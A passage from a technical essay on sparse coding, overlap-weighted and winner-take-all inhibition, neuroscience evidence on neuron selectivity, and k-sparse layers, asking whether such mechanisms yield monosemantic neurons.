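∂E/∂aᵢ = −bᵢ + aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ + λ.

At the minimum, this slope is zero for every active element. For an inactive element it is zero or positive, so that activating the element would not reduce the cost. Both conditions become simpler with a new quantity,

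uᵢ = bᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ,

which measures how well element i matches what remains of the input after subtracting the contributions of all the other elements. The minimum is then the point at which every coefficient satisfies

aᵢ = max(0, uᵢ − λ).

An element is active only if its match to the remainder exceeds the threshold λ. The difficulty is that each u depends on the other coefficients, which depend on their own u's. The LCA solves this by treating uᵢ as the internal state of a neuron and aᵢ as its output, and letting the states change over time:

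τ duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ

The constant τ sets how fast the states change. When they stop changing, the left side is zero and uᵢ equals the value defined above, so the resting state meets the conditions for a minimum. With this penalty, every local minimum of the cost is also a global minimum, so a resting state always has the lowest possible cost.

*The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (2020) compares the process to charging a leaky cell. Neurons that match the input well charge fastest and cross the threshold first, then suppress other neurons in proportion to how similar their dictionary elements are. A neuron below the threshold outputs exactly zero and does not inhibit other neurons, even though its internal state may be well above zero.

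The threshold function determines the penalty. The function above, called soft thresholding, subtracts λ from every active coefficient, while hard thresholding leaves a coefficient unchanged once it passes λ. *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* (2012), which applies the LCA to sound, notes that the algorithm can approximately minimize either the sum of the coefficients or the number of active ones. Hard thresholding corresponds more closely to minimizing the number, but the objective function can then have several local minima, so the result may depend on the starting point.

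### An example with three elements

Suppose elements 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.8, and element 3 is perpendicular to both. The input is element 1 plus half of element 3, and λ is 0.1. The drive of each neuron is the strength with which the input matches its element, so the three drives are 1, 0.8 and 0.5.

All the states start at zero. Neuron 1 has the strongest drive and crosses the threshold first, but neuron 2 soon follows, and for a while they inhibit each other. The outputs change as follows.

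| Time, in units of τ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.40 |
| At rest | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |

Neuron 2 reaches its highest output at about 1.4 and then declines. Inhibition from neuron 1 leaves neuron 2's state at 0.08, below the threshold, by the same arithmetic as for elements A and B earlier. Neuron 3 overlaps with neither of the others, so its state stays at 0.5 and its output at 0.4. The network finds the two elements that make up the input, with each coefficient 0.1 too small because of the soft threshold. The error is 1.6% of the input's squared length.

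Keeping only the two largest drives would select neurons 1 and 2. Using their drives as coefficients gives an error of 71%, because the reconstruction contains a large amount of element 2, which isn't in the input, and none of element 3, which is. Even with the best coefficients for elements 1 and 2, the error is 20%, and the best coefficient for element 2 is zero. Keeping a different number of drives doesn't help, because keeping one leaves out element 3 and keeping three includes element 2.

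### Overlap-weighted, divisive and winner-take-all inhibition

In the LCA, a neuron inhibits others only to the extent that their elements resemble its own. Many other models described as using lateral inhibition don't weight it by this similarity. Divisive inhibition scales down every neuron according to the total activity of a group, and winner-take-all inhibition silences all but the most active neurons.

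The best-known form of divisive inhibition is the normalization model, which David Heeger developed in the early 1990s to describe cells in the visual cortex. It divides a cell's response to the pattern in its receptive field by a constant plus a measure of local contrast. A simple version for the example is bᵢ / (0.2 + Σⱼ bⱼ). The drives add up to 2.3, so each is divided by 2.5, and neuron 2 still has 80% of neuron 1's activity. Normalization keeps responses within a useful range when contrast changes, but it doesn't determine which of two similar elements is present.

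Softmax, the function that softmax linear units use to make neurons compete, also divides by a total, but it first replaces each drive with its exponential, which exaggerates the differences between drives. Multiplying the drives by 10 before applying softmax exaggerates the differences further, giving 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. This is closer to picking a single winner, but it almost eliminates neuron 3's activity and leaves neuron 2 partly active, which is the reverse of the correct answer.

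| Rule | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, before inhibition | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Overlap-weighted (LCA) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Divisive | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Softmax | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Two winners | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |

Divisive and winner-take-all inhibition never reverse the order of the drives, so neither can silence neuron 2, which has the larger drive, while neuron 3 remains active. Overlap-weighted inhibition can, because it depends on the overlap between each pair of neurons as well as the size of each drive.

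Winner-take-all inhibition also has a basis in biology. Osaulenko and Ulianych (2021), in *Formation of Cell Assemblies with Iterative Winners-Take-All Computation and Excitation-Inhibition Balance*, cite Kenyon cells in the fruit fly's olfactory system, which receive inhibition from just one cell. That cell can respond to their overall activity, but it can't provide separate inhibition between each pair of neurons. k-winners-take-all models this by setting a common threshold that exactly k neurons pass. Osaulenko and Ulianych object that k is the same for every input, whereas the number of active biological neurons varies. For example, it falls when a stimulus becomes familiar.

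In their alternative, the threshold starts at the level of the strongest excitation and falls step by step to zero. Neurons that become active later receive inhibition from those already active, so the number of active neurons depends on the input. However, the inhibitory weights start as random zeros and ones, so at first a neuron is no more likely to suppress a similar neuron than a dissimilar one. Adding inhibitory connections therefore doesn't by itself weight inhibition by overlap, and the weights have to come from the dictionary or from suitable learning.

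### A reason to expect monosemantic neurons

Overlap-weighted inhibition is the most direct reason to expect monosemantic neurons. Suppose element 1 in the example represents Korean text and element 2 represents HTTP requests. Without the inhibition, neuron 2 responds to either one, so it is polysemantic. Superposition creates this situation by giving unrelated features overlapping directions. With the inhibition, neuron 2 is inactive on Korean text unless the input also contains a component that element 1 doesn't account for.

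This argument assumes that each dictionary element already corresponds to one feature. The LCA will find a sparse code with any dictionary, even a random one, and a neuron can be no more meaningful than its dictionary element. Földiák similarly notes that a code that assigns each item a random set of neurons can be as sparse as one in which every neuron represents a meaningful property. Decorrelation doesn't guarantee meaningful neurons either. Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, describe near-independence as necessary but not sufficient for an "explicit" code, in which separate parts represent separate aspects of an item.

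A threshold alone can sometimes silence the wrong neurons, without inhibition. If every overlap were 0.05, a single active feature of strength 1 would drive the wrong neurons at 0.05, and a threshold of 0.1 would keep them silent. But ten such features could together drive a wrong neuron at up to 0.5, and a threshold high enough to block that would also remove many weak features that are present. Inhibition is more useful when overlaps are large or many features are active at once.

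A layer could also learn during training to separate overlapping elements through its forward weights. In the example, a filter equal to (φ₂ − 0.8 φ₁) / 0.36 gives a response of 1 to element 2 and 0 to elements 1 and 3. With corresponding filters for the other elements, the drives would be 1, 0 and 0.5, and keeping the two largest would give the right answer in a single pass. Winner-take-all inhibition might therefore accompany monosemantic neurons in a trained network even though the inhibition ignores overlap.

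But linear filters cannot do this for a whole overcomplete dictionary. Separating n elements completely requires n independent outputs, and linear filters cannot produce more independent outputs than the input has dimensions. The same limit applies to features in superposition, so a nonlinear step has to determine which ones are present. Overlap-weighted inhibition does this with an explicit rule, while a divisive or winner-take-all layer relies on its learned weights and the threshold or competition to approximate the answer well enough.

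### The cost of repeated inhibition

The LCA needs many rounds of computation for each input, and similar elements make it slower. While neurons 1 and 2 are both active, the difference between their states approaches its final value with a time constant of τ/(1 − 0.8) = 5τ. If the overlap were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the time constant would be 20τ. Stopping early leaves the wrong neurons partly active. For example, neuron 2 still has an output of 0.13 after 5τ.

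Zylberberg and colleagues simulated SAILnet for 50 steps on each image patch. The forward weights connect 256 pixels to 1,536 neurons, so calculating the drives takes about 393,000 multiplications. The neurons have about 2.4 million inhibitory connections among themselves. Using all of these at every step would take about 118 million multiplications per patch, 300 times as many as the drives. The number of inhibitory connections grows with the square of the number of neurons, and the researchers found much larger networks prohibitive to train.

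Lateral inhibition takes far less computation if the hardware can skip inactive neurons. Each of SAILnet's 75 spikes per patch reaches 1,535 other neurons, which requires about 115,000 additions in total, fewer than a third of the operations needed for the drives. Neuromorphic chips, whose artificial neurons communicate through brief events, can take advantage of this sparsity. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) runs the LCA on one such chip. Its dictionary elements are small filters that repeat across the image, so each neuron needs inhibitory connections only to neurons that cover nearby parts of the image.

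Language models generally run on hardware designed to multiply whole matrices, where scattered zeros save little time. In a transformer's MLP layer with four times as many neurons as the token vector has entries, a full matrix of inhibitory weights would be four times as large as the expansion matrix, which produces the drives. The layer could avoid storing the inhibitory weights by reconstructing the input from the active neurons at each step and comparing the remainder with every element. Each step would then take about as much computation as two passes through the expansion matrix, so 50 steps would take about 100 times as much as the usual single pass. The steps must also run one after another because each depends on the last. K-winners-take-all needs one pass and a search for the k largest values, with no inhibitory weights to store.

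## How selective biological neurons are

One argument for building sparse activity or lateral inhibition into an artificial network is that the brain already has few cells active at once and one meaning per cell. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a cell that fires on few images can still respond to several unrelated things, just as a rarely active artificial neuron can be polysemantic. Recordings from animals and people support the first claim better than the second, and neuroscientists disagree about whether the visual cortex is optimized for sparse activity at all.

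### Sparse responses in visual cortex

A cell in the primary visual cortex fires when a suitable pattern falls in a small part of the visual field, its classical receptive field. The area around it, the nonclassical receptive field, changes how strongly the cell responds but doesn't by itself make the cell fire. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded from these cells in awake macaques while the animals looked freely at natural scenes and during simulated natural vision. Stimulating the surrounding area made individual cells more selective, made the population's activity sparser, and greatly reduced the correlation between pairs of cells. Vinje and Gallant trace these effects to both excitatory and suppressive influences from the surround, while Zylberberg and colleagues attribute such effects to inhibition.

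Sparse activity doesn't show that the cortex is optimizing for sparseness, because any population of selective cells will be fairly sparse. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, therefore looked at how sparseness changes. They used a measure that compares the average firing rate r with the average squared rate:

S = (1 − ⟨r⟩² / ⟨r²⟩) / (1 − 1/N)

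The averages are taken over N moments of a film when scoring a single cell, and over N cells when scoring a population at one moment. If N is four, a cell that fires equally at all four moments scores 0, and a cell that fires at only one of them scores 1. The score doesn't depend on what the film shows, so a cell that fires on two unrelated scenes gets the same score as one that fires equally often on two views of the same object.

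Berkes and colleagues reasoned that if the visual cortex learns a sparse code, as Olshausen and Field's model does, its activity should become sparser with visual experience. Activity should also become less sparse under anaesthesia, which weakens the connections among cortical cells but leaves most of the visual input intact. This would reduce competition between overlapping elements, so more of them would be active. A sparse coding model trained on natural images showed both effects.

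The animals showed the opposite. The researchers recorded 25 minutes of responses to film scenes through 16 electrodes in 15 ferrets, aged from about 30 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days. Sparseness fell with age on all three measures, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. The cells' responses also became more dependent on one another, contrary to Barlow's ideal of independent detectors. In 39 units recorded from three adult rats, activity was least sparse when the animals were awake and became sparser with higher doses of anaesthetic.

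The ferret result is weaker evidence than it looks, because activity can become less sparse even as a network learns a sparse code. This happens under Földiák's threshold rule when neurons start below their target firing rate, since the rule makes them easier to activate. In the rats, anaesthesia also suppresses background firing, which alone can raise S. A cell with rates of 2, 1, 1 and 1 scores 0.14, but subtracting a constant background of 1 raises its score to 1. However, there was also a rise in a simpler measure that counts inactive units and isn't affected by a constant background.

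Each electrode may also have picked up several cells, which lowers the measured sparseness. Berkes and colleagues argue that comparisons between conditions are still valid, which seems fair if the number of cells per electrode stays about the same. The absolute sparseness values they measured agree with earlier reports of high sparseness. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that the visual cortex maximizes sparseness, but not against the observation that its activity is sparse.

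### Concept cells

The best-known candidates for cells with a single meaning are in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) found cells in this region that responded to very different pictures of the same person or landmark. Some also responded to the person's written name. The press called one of them the "Halle Berry neuron".

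According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, such cells responded to an average of only 1 to 3% of the pictures shown. Researchers could tell from the cells' firing who was in a picture but generally not which picture of that person it was, so the cells represent something closer to a concept than to an image. They also fire at other times. One hippocampal cell that responded selectively to Stonehenge fired about once every two seconds on average, with 45% of its spikes in response to that picture and the rest during other pictures or between trials.

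If a person recognizes 10,000 people, places and objects, a cell that responds to 1% of them responds to 100. An experiment that shows only 100 pictures can't reveal how many things a cell responds to. Suppose a cell responds to 50 of the 10,000 items, and researchers show 100 items chosen at random. The cell will respond to none of them about 61% of the time, to exactly one about 30%, and to two or more about 9%. Of such cells that respond at all, about three-quarters would therefore seem to have a single meaning. In 2006 Waydo and colleagues estimated that each concept cell probably responds to many more stimuli than the experimenters had shown.

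*The Value of Failure in Science* notes that Quian Quiroga does not regard concept cells as "grandmother cells", hypothetical cells that each represent one person or thing. On the sparse coding view, a small group of cells represents each concept, and a cell can belong to more than one group. It is less clear how closely a cell's concepts are related. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who viewed 100 images from 10 categories. A classifier trained on the population's activity could recognize the category of images it hadn't encountered in training. The population's activity thus reflects categories as well as individual items, but this doesn't establish that each cell's concepts are related.

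Recent studies of the hippocampus find sparse coding only under some conditions. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* reports signs of it only for items that people later remembered and that had raised a cell's firing when first presented. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports that information about five visual categories was spread across many of the 721 neurons studied in 24 people, with each neuron contributing only at certain times.

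### Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex

Cells in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and flexible behavior, often respond to combinations of variables, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues analyzed prefrontal recordings from monkeys performing a memory task. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* summarizes their finding that population activity has more dimensions when cells respond to nonlinear mixtures of conditions than when they respond to single conditions or linear mixtures.

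The extra dimensions make more decisions possible. Suppose a is 0 or 1 depending on which of two pictures a monkey saw, b is 0 or 1 depending on which of two rules applies, and the monkey must look left whenever a and b differ. No weighted sum of a and b with a threshold can pick out those cases. Adding a neuron that computes a + b doesn't help, because its output is already a weighted sum of a and b. But if a neuron computes a × b, the weighted sum a + b − 2ab is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. There are 16 ways to divide the four combinations of picture and rule into "left" and "not left". A linear readout can produce 14 of them from a and b alone, and all 16 with the product neuron.

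A neuron can have mixed selectivity without being polysemantic. The product neuron responds only to one picture under one rule, which is a single condition. A neuron that computes a + b responds to either variable, so its activity is ambiguous. Prefrontal cortex therefore shows that not every cell represents just one variable, but some of its mixed cells might still have a fairly simple description.

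Random wiring could produce mixed cells without any learning. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) found that fixed random connections only partially explain the selectivity recorded in monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two pictures. Researchers disagree about how common linear and nonlinear mixing are. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes linear mixing as marginal in recordings, while *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in prefrontal and parietal cortex, with more in prefrontal. In a number comparison task, *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found some prefrontal cells that responded to only one variable (number, order or decision)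 and others that combined several.

### An energy argument for one factor per neuron

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) offer a theory of when cells specialize. It starts from the facts that biological neurons can't have negative firing rates and that they use energy to fire. The theory concerns factors, which are properties that vary between inputs, such as an animal's position.

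Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, vary uniformly between −1 and 1. A neuron that represents only one factor needs a baseline rate of 1 to keep its activity from going below zero. If two neurons instead represent (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2, each can fall to −1.41 and needs a baseline of 1.41. Both codes carry the same information, but the average squared activity, summed over the two neurons, is 2.67 when each neuron represents one factor and 4.67 when each mixes both. If rates could be negative, neither code would need a baseline, and the sum would be 0.67 for both.

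Their first theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that the factors are independent, with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a, and that activity is a linear function of the factors, z = Me + b. The total variance of the neurons is fixed at C, since otherwise the cheapest network would be silent. With the lowest possible baselines, the average squared activity is

E|z|² = (1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|,

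where Mⱼₖ is the weight of factor k in neuron j. The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if no neuron responds to more than one factor.

Whittington and colleagues tested the idea in networks with ReLU and penalties on squared activity and squared weights. The weight penalty keeps the network from evading the activity penalty by shrinking its activity and enlarging its weights to compensate. A network with one hidden layer and six factors developed a separate group of neurons for each factor, but removing any of the constraints left the factors mixed. In deeper networks with nonlinear data, the early layers stayed mixed and the later ones separated the factors.

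A sparsity penalty did not have the same effect. In the two-factor example, if activity can be negative, the average of |z₁| + |z₂| is 1 for the separate code and 0.94 for the mixed one, so the penalty slightly favours mixing. This result differs from sparse coding of images because these two factors are rarely near zero. For categories that occur one at a time, both a sparsity penalty and non-negativity combined with energy costs led to separate neurons in their simulations.

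Whittington and colleagues published a second theorem for networks that receive mixtures of the factors, then corrected it after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error. The corrected theorem holds only if activity is linear in the factors, which leaves an important gap in the theory. Their counterexample takes the two mixtures u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2 and uses four neurons that compute ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). Subtracting the second from the first gives u, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives v, so a linear readout can recover both factors exactly without a baseline. The average squared activity is 0.67, half that of the best linear code with readout weights of the same total size, yet every neuron depends on both factors. Splitting e₁ and e₂ themselves in this way also gives an average squared activity of 0.67, so minimizing energy doesn't favor neurons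 that each depend on one factor.

The retina splits signals in a similar way, with ON cells that respond to increases in light and OFF cells that respond to decreases. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) explains why this split is optimal for dense retinal codes but not for sparse cortical ones.

### Joint range matters more than independence

Factors in the world are rarely independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out which dependencies matter. Their theory also assumes a linear code, along with exact reconstruction and more neurons than factors. For two factors s₁ and s₂, measured from their means and with signs chosen so that neither minimum is further from zero than the maximum, separate neurons are optimal if

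(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. The squared terms are the costs of the baselines, and the remaining term accounts for correlation.

Suppose the factors are uncorrelated, both weights are 1 and both minimums are −1. Separate neurons then have a total baseline penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If both factors can reach their minimum together, a mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2, which carries a penalty of 4. But if that combination never occurs and the sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron's penalty is only 1. The optimal code therefore depends on whether extreme values can occur together, even if they seldom do. In one of the researchers' tests, removing a single data point at a corner of the range changed the optimal code. The code is this sensitive because reconstruction must be perfect. If the network can make small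 errors, very rare points don't affect the code.

The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks that identified which region of an image contained a lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. Excluding combinations at the corners caused single neurons to mix the two factors, but excluding the whole diagonal did not.

Joint range may also explain a disagreement between two experiments on grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced positions as a rodent moves around. In the first, the cells' firing patterns warped toward rewards, so they represented both position and reward, while in the second they remained purely spatial. Rewards were related to position in both experiments, but only the first made some combinations of the two impossible. When Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a similar task, separate neurons represented position and reward until every room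 had its rewards in the same fixed places.

Some neurons appear mixed only because of what researchers measure. In another simulation, each neuron tracked one of three objects whose positions were correlated. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would think the third object's neurons were mixed. Correlations can mislead researchers even when they measure the right variables. *INTENSE* (2026) tested a method for finding selectivity on synthetic neurons that each responded to one variable, using behavior recorded from 16 mice. Although the method includes a step to remove misleading labels, it still labeled some of these neurons as responding to two or more variables. For most types of neuron, this error was more common when the neuron carried more information about its variable.

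### What "brain-like" can justify

Evidence from the brain is a good reason to try sparse activity and inhibition in artificial networks, but it does not show that the resulting neurons will each have one meaning. A designer could just as easily cite prefrontal cortex in favour of neurons that mix variables. A resemblance to concept cells would not show that a neuron has one meaning either, because a cell that responds to one picture in a hundred may respond to many other things that the experiment did not test.

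The energy theory is more useful to a designer because it gives conditions to check. A designer can easily require non-negative activity and penalize activity and weights. It is harder to ensure that the important factors can take extreme values in any combination, or that the network represents them linearly. The theory also requires at least one neuron for each factor, so it doesn't predict monosemantic neurons in the networks where superposition is the problem.

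The theory's conditions do not include a limit on the number of active neurons. The closest support for such a limit comes from Whittington and colleagues' simulation of categories, which resemble the rare features of a language model more than continuous factors do. But that simulation had six categories and ten neurons, and only one category was present at a time.

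## k-winners-take-all and lateral-inhibition layers in trained networks

The simplest way to force sparse activity in an artificial network is to add a layer in which only k neurons can be active, then train the network by gradient descent as usual. Some researchers instead use softer forms of competition, which they call lateral inhibition. Most of these experiments use image classifiers or other small networks. They usually measure accuracy, resistance to noise, or which parts of an image affect the output, and seldom examine what individual neurons respond to.

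### The forward and backward rules

A k-winners-take-all layer first computes a drive for each neuron by multiplying the input by the neuron's weights and adding a bias. It then keeps the k largest drives and sets the rest to zero. ReLU sets drives below a fixed threshold of zero to zero, while here the threshold is the kth largest drive, which changes with the input. A neuron can therefore have a strongly positive drive and still output zero. The layer also has k winners on every input, even if no neuron matches the input well.

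In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), Makhzani and Frey applied this rule to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a hidden layer. Their network computes z = Wᵀx + b, sets all but the k largest entries of z to zero, and reconstructs the input as x′ = Wz + b′. Top-k selection is its only nonlinearity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) credits them with using top-k in place of the usual penalty on activations. Unlike soft thresholding, top-k does not shrink the values it keeps.

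Training requires calculating how the error would change if each drive changed slightly. A small change in a winner's drive changes its output by the same amount, so the gradient passes through unchanged. A loser's output stays at zero, so its gradient is zero. A neuron's weights therefore change only on inputs for which it wins. The gradient also doesn't reflect the jump in output when a loser becomes a winner. For example, if the kth largest drive is 0.8 and a loser's drive rises from 0.79 to 0.81, its output jumps from 0 to 0.81.

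This can affect what a neuron represents. In the earlier three-element example, the input was element 1 plus half of element 3, and keeping the two largest drives wrongly selected neurons 1 and 2. If a k-sparse autoencoder without biases starts with those elements as its weights, the gradients of half the squared error are as follows.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
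| Output | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Gradient at the output | 0.64 | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Gradient passed to the drive | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0 |

The negative gradient for neuron 3 means the error would fall if its output rose, but the layer blocks this gradient. If the network saw only this input, neurons 1 and 2 would gradually take on part of element 3, and neuron 3 would never change. The reconstruction would improve, but the two winners would become more mixed. Inputs containing only element 3 would counteract this, so the result depends on how often the elements occur together.

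### Neurons that never win

A neuron that never wins receives no gradient, so it stays unused. Makhzani and Frey call such neurons "dead" and found them when k was small, such as 15 winners among 1,000 neurons. In the first few passes through the data, the network assigned individual neurons to whole groups of training images. Those neurons kept winning and improving, while the others did not change.

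"k-Sparse Autoencoders" uses a form of annealing, starting with a large k and reducing it, so that every neuron has a reasonable chance of winning and learning something useful early in training. To reach k = 15, it starts at 100, lowers k steadily over the first half of training, and holds it at 15 for the second half.

Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, used boosting instead, which favours neurons that have rarely won. The layer keeps a running average dᵢ of how often neuron i wins and multiplies the neuron's drive by

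bᵢ = exp(β(k/n − dᵢ)),

where n is the number of neurons and β sets the strength of the boost. The layer uses the boosted drives only to choose the winners, which then output their original drives. Suppose that 10% of neurons should win and β is 1.5, one of the values that Ahmad and Scheinkman used. The factor is 1.16 for a neuron that never wins and 0.26 for one that always wins, so the first can beat the second with less than a quarter of its drive. Most of the effect comes from holding back the frequent winners. Boosting can't rescue a neuron whose drive is always negative, because multiplying by a factor above 1 makes the drive more negative.

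Like Földiák's threshold rule, boosting pushes all neurons to be active equally often. Ahmad and Scheinkman want this because it makes the fullest use of the layer. But features don't occur equally often. If a feature appears in 1% of images and its neuron has a target of winning on 10%, boosting pushes the neuron to win on other images too. So although boosting revives dead neurons, it could make some of the others less specific.

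Another option is to re-initialise a dead neuron. For example, its new weights could copy an input that the network reconstructs badly, so that it wins when similar inputs appear. Re-initialisation doesn't require every neuron to win equally often.

Both studies also let more neurons win after training than during it. Ahmad and Scheinkman raised k by 50%, and Makhzani and Frey got their best digit classification by tripling k from 25 to 75. The extra winners would have lost during training, when the network learned nothing from activations that weak. An interpretability test should therefore use the value of k that the network uses at inference.

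### How k changes what an autoencoder learns

Makhzani and Frey trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden neurons on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. With k = 100, the neurons learned very local features, such as small pieces of a stroke. With k = 40, the strokes became longer, because the network had to reconstruct the whole digit with fewer active neurons. With k = 10, the features were so global that they no longer divided the digit into parts.

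Makhzani and Frey tested how useful the features were by freezing them and training a linear classifier on top. The error rate was 1.54% at k = 40, 1.35% at k = 25 and 2.10% at k = 10, compared with 7.20% for raw pixels. The best other feature-learning method they tried reached 1.60%. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, an intermediate value was again best, k = 150 with 4,000 neurons. These results show that the best k depends on the data and that making activity sparser eventually reduces performance.

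The number of winners sets both how many features are active and how large they are. A neuron that responds to a short stroke and one that responds to most of a digit might each have a single meaning, so a change from local to global features doesn't show whether the neurons became more monosemantic. Makhzani and Frey showed pictures of the weights and measured classification error, but didn't count how many different things activated each neuron.

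They also trained the network on small patches of photographs and obtained localized edge filters similar to those of sparse coding. The network learned these without weighting inhibition by overlap. Makhzani and Frey explain this with a theorem. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two dictionary elements of length 1, and suppose that an input is an exact sum of k elements with positive coefficients, from z₁ (the largest) to zₖ (the smallest). Keeping the k largest drives then finds the right elements if

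kμ ≤ zₖ / (2z₁).

The theorem holds because overlaps can lower a correct element's drive by at most kμz₁ and can give a wrong element at most the same amount of drive. The condition is strict, since with 25 elements of equal strength, no overlap can be greater than 0.02. Top-k may still succeed when overlaps are larger, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Makhzani and Frey argue that a network that learns to reconstruct its inputs must have learned elements with small enough overlaps. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which shows that small overlaps are sufficient, not necessary. A network can also reduce its error by mixing elements, as the example above shows. The edge filters are better evidence that top-k training can produce readable features, at least for image patches.

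### Sparse activity and noise

Ahmad and Scheinkman's argument for the robustness of sparse codes begins with binary patterns. Suppose a stored pattern has 24 active neurons, and another pattern matches it if it shares at least 12 of them. If half of all neurons are active in a random pattern, the chance of a false match is about 58%, however many neurons there are. If only 24 of 1,000 neurons are active, their formula gives a chance of less than one in 10¹⁴. A sparse pattern in a wide layer can therefore contain large errors without being confused with others.

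"How Can We Be So Dense?" (Ahmad and Scheinkman, 2019) compares sparse and dense convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, on noisy MNIST digits. The sparse network combined k-winners layers with a hidden layer in which only 30% of the weights were non-zero. The noise turned up to half of the pixels nearly white. Averaged over 11 noise levels, including none, the sparse network's accuracy was 94.3% and the dense network's was 88.2%. On clean images, the sparse network was slightly worse, at 99.09% compared with 99.31%. On spoken commands, the two had about the same accuracy without noise, but the sparse network gave 29% more correct answers over all noise levels.

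The benefit came more from sparse activity than from sparse weights. A network with k-winners layers and dense weights still beat the dense network on noisy digits. When the hidden layer had sparse weights but no limit on active neurons, the score fell to 64%, well below the dense network's.

In Ahmad and Scheinkman's speech network, sparse activity and weights reduced the number of non-zero multiplications between layers by a factor of 10 to 20. However, their networks ran no faster than dense ones because the software couldn't skip the multiplications by zero. Ahmad and Scheinkman say this may be difficult to fix because the winners change with every input.

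Ahmad and Scheinkman didn't measure interpretability, and their argument about false matches applies equally to the random codes that Földiák mentioned. Osaulenko and Ulianych note that even a k-winners-take-all layer with random weights gives similar inputs similar sets of winners.

### A softmax layer that strengthens the winner

Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024), in *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, added a softer form of competition to image classifiers. At each position in the image, their lateral inhibition layer takes the activations a of all the neurons that look at that position and computes

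zᵢ = aᵢ (1 + softmax(a)ᵢ).

If three neurons have activations of 2, 1 and 0, their softmax values are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer multiplies each activation by one plus its softmax value, which gives outputs of 3.33, 1.24 and 0. The strongest neuron gains the most, but the second also becomes more active. The layer therefore increases contrast without setting any active neuron to zero, so it doesn't by itself make activity sparse. Softmax linear units multiply each activation by its softmax value alone, which reduces positive activations.

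The layer also changes how neurons learn. The gradient for neuron i with respect to its own activation is

1 + sᵢ + aᵢ sᵢ (1 − sᵢ),

where sᵢ is its softmax value. In the example, this multiplies the gradients of the three neurons by 2.11, 1.43 and 1.09, so the winner's weights tend to change the most. Unlike k-winners-take-all, the layer still lets the other neurons learn. There is some true inhibition as well, since raising the second neuron's activation by 0.1 lowers the first neuron's output by about 0.03.

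The gradient can become unstable for large activations. If two neurons share the softmax equally, the gradient is multiplied by 1.5 + aᵢ/4, which is 3 at an activation of 6, zero at −6, and negative below that. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras therefore tried limiting activations to the range from −6 to 6, and separately tried stronger weight decay.

The effect on accuracy was small. With the same weight decay, the layer lowered the average error on MNIST in 9 of 17 network configurations and raised it in 8. On CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy in all nine comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras let weight decay differ between networks with and without the layer, which might explain part of that gain.

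Their explanations use groups of neurons rather than individual ones. They list the most active neurons at each position in order of strength, then group these lists into at most 96 motifs with an algorithm designed to find recurring patterns in DNA. A simple probabilistic classifier then predicts the network's answer from the motifs that appear in an image. In one MNIST network, the classifier agreed with the network on 9.8% of images when it used motifs from the first level, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. Agreement rose to 53% at the fifth level and 99.6% at the eighth and last.

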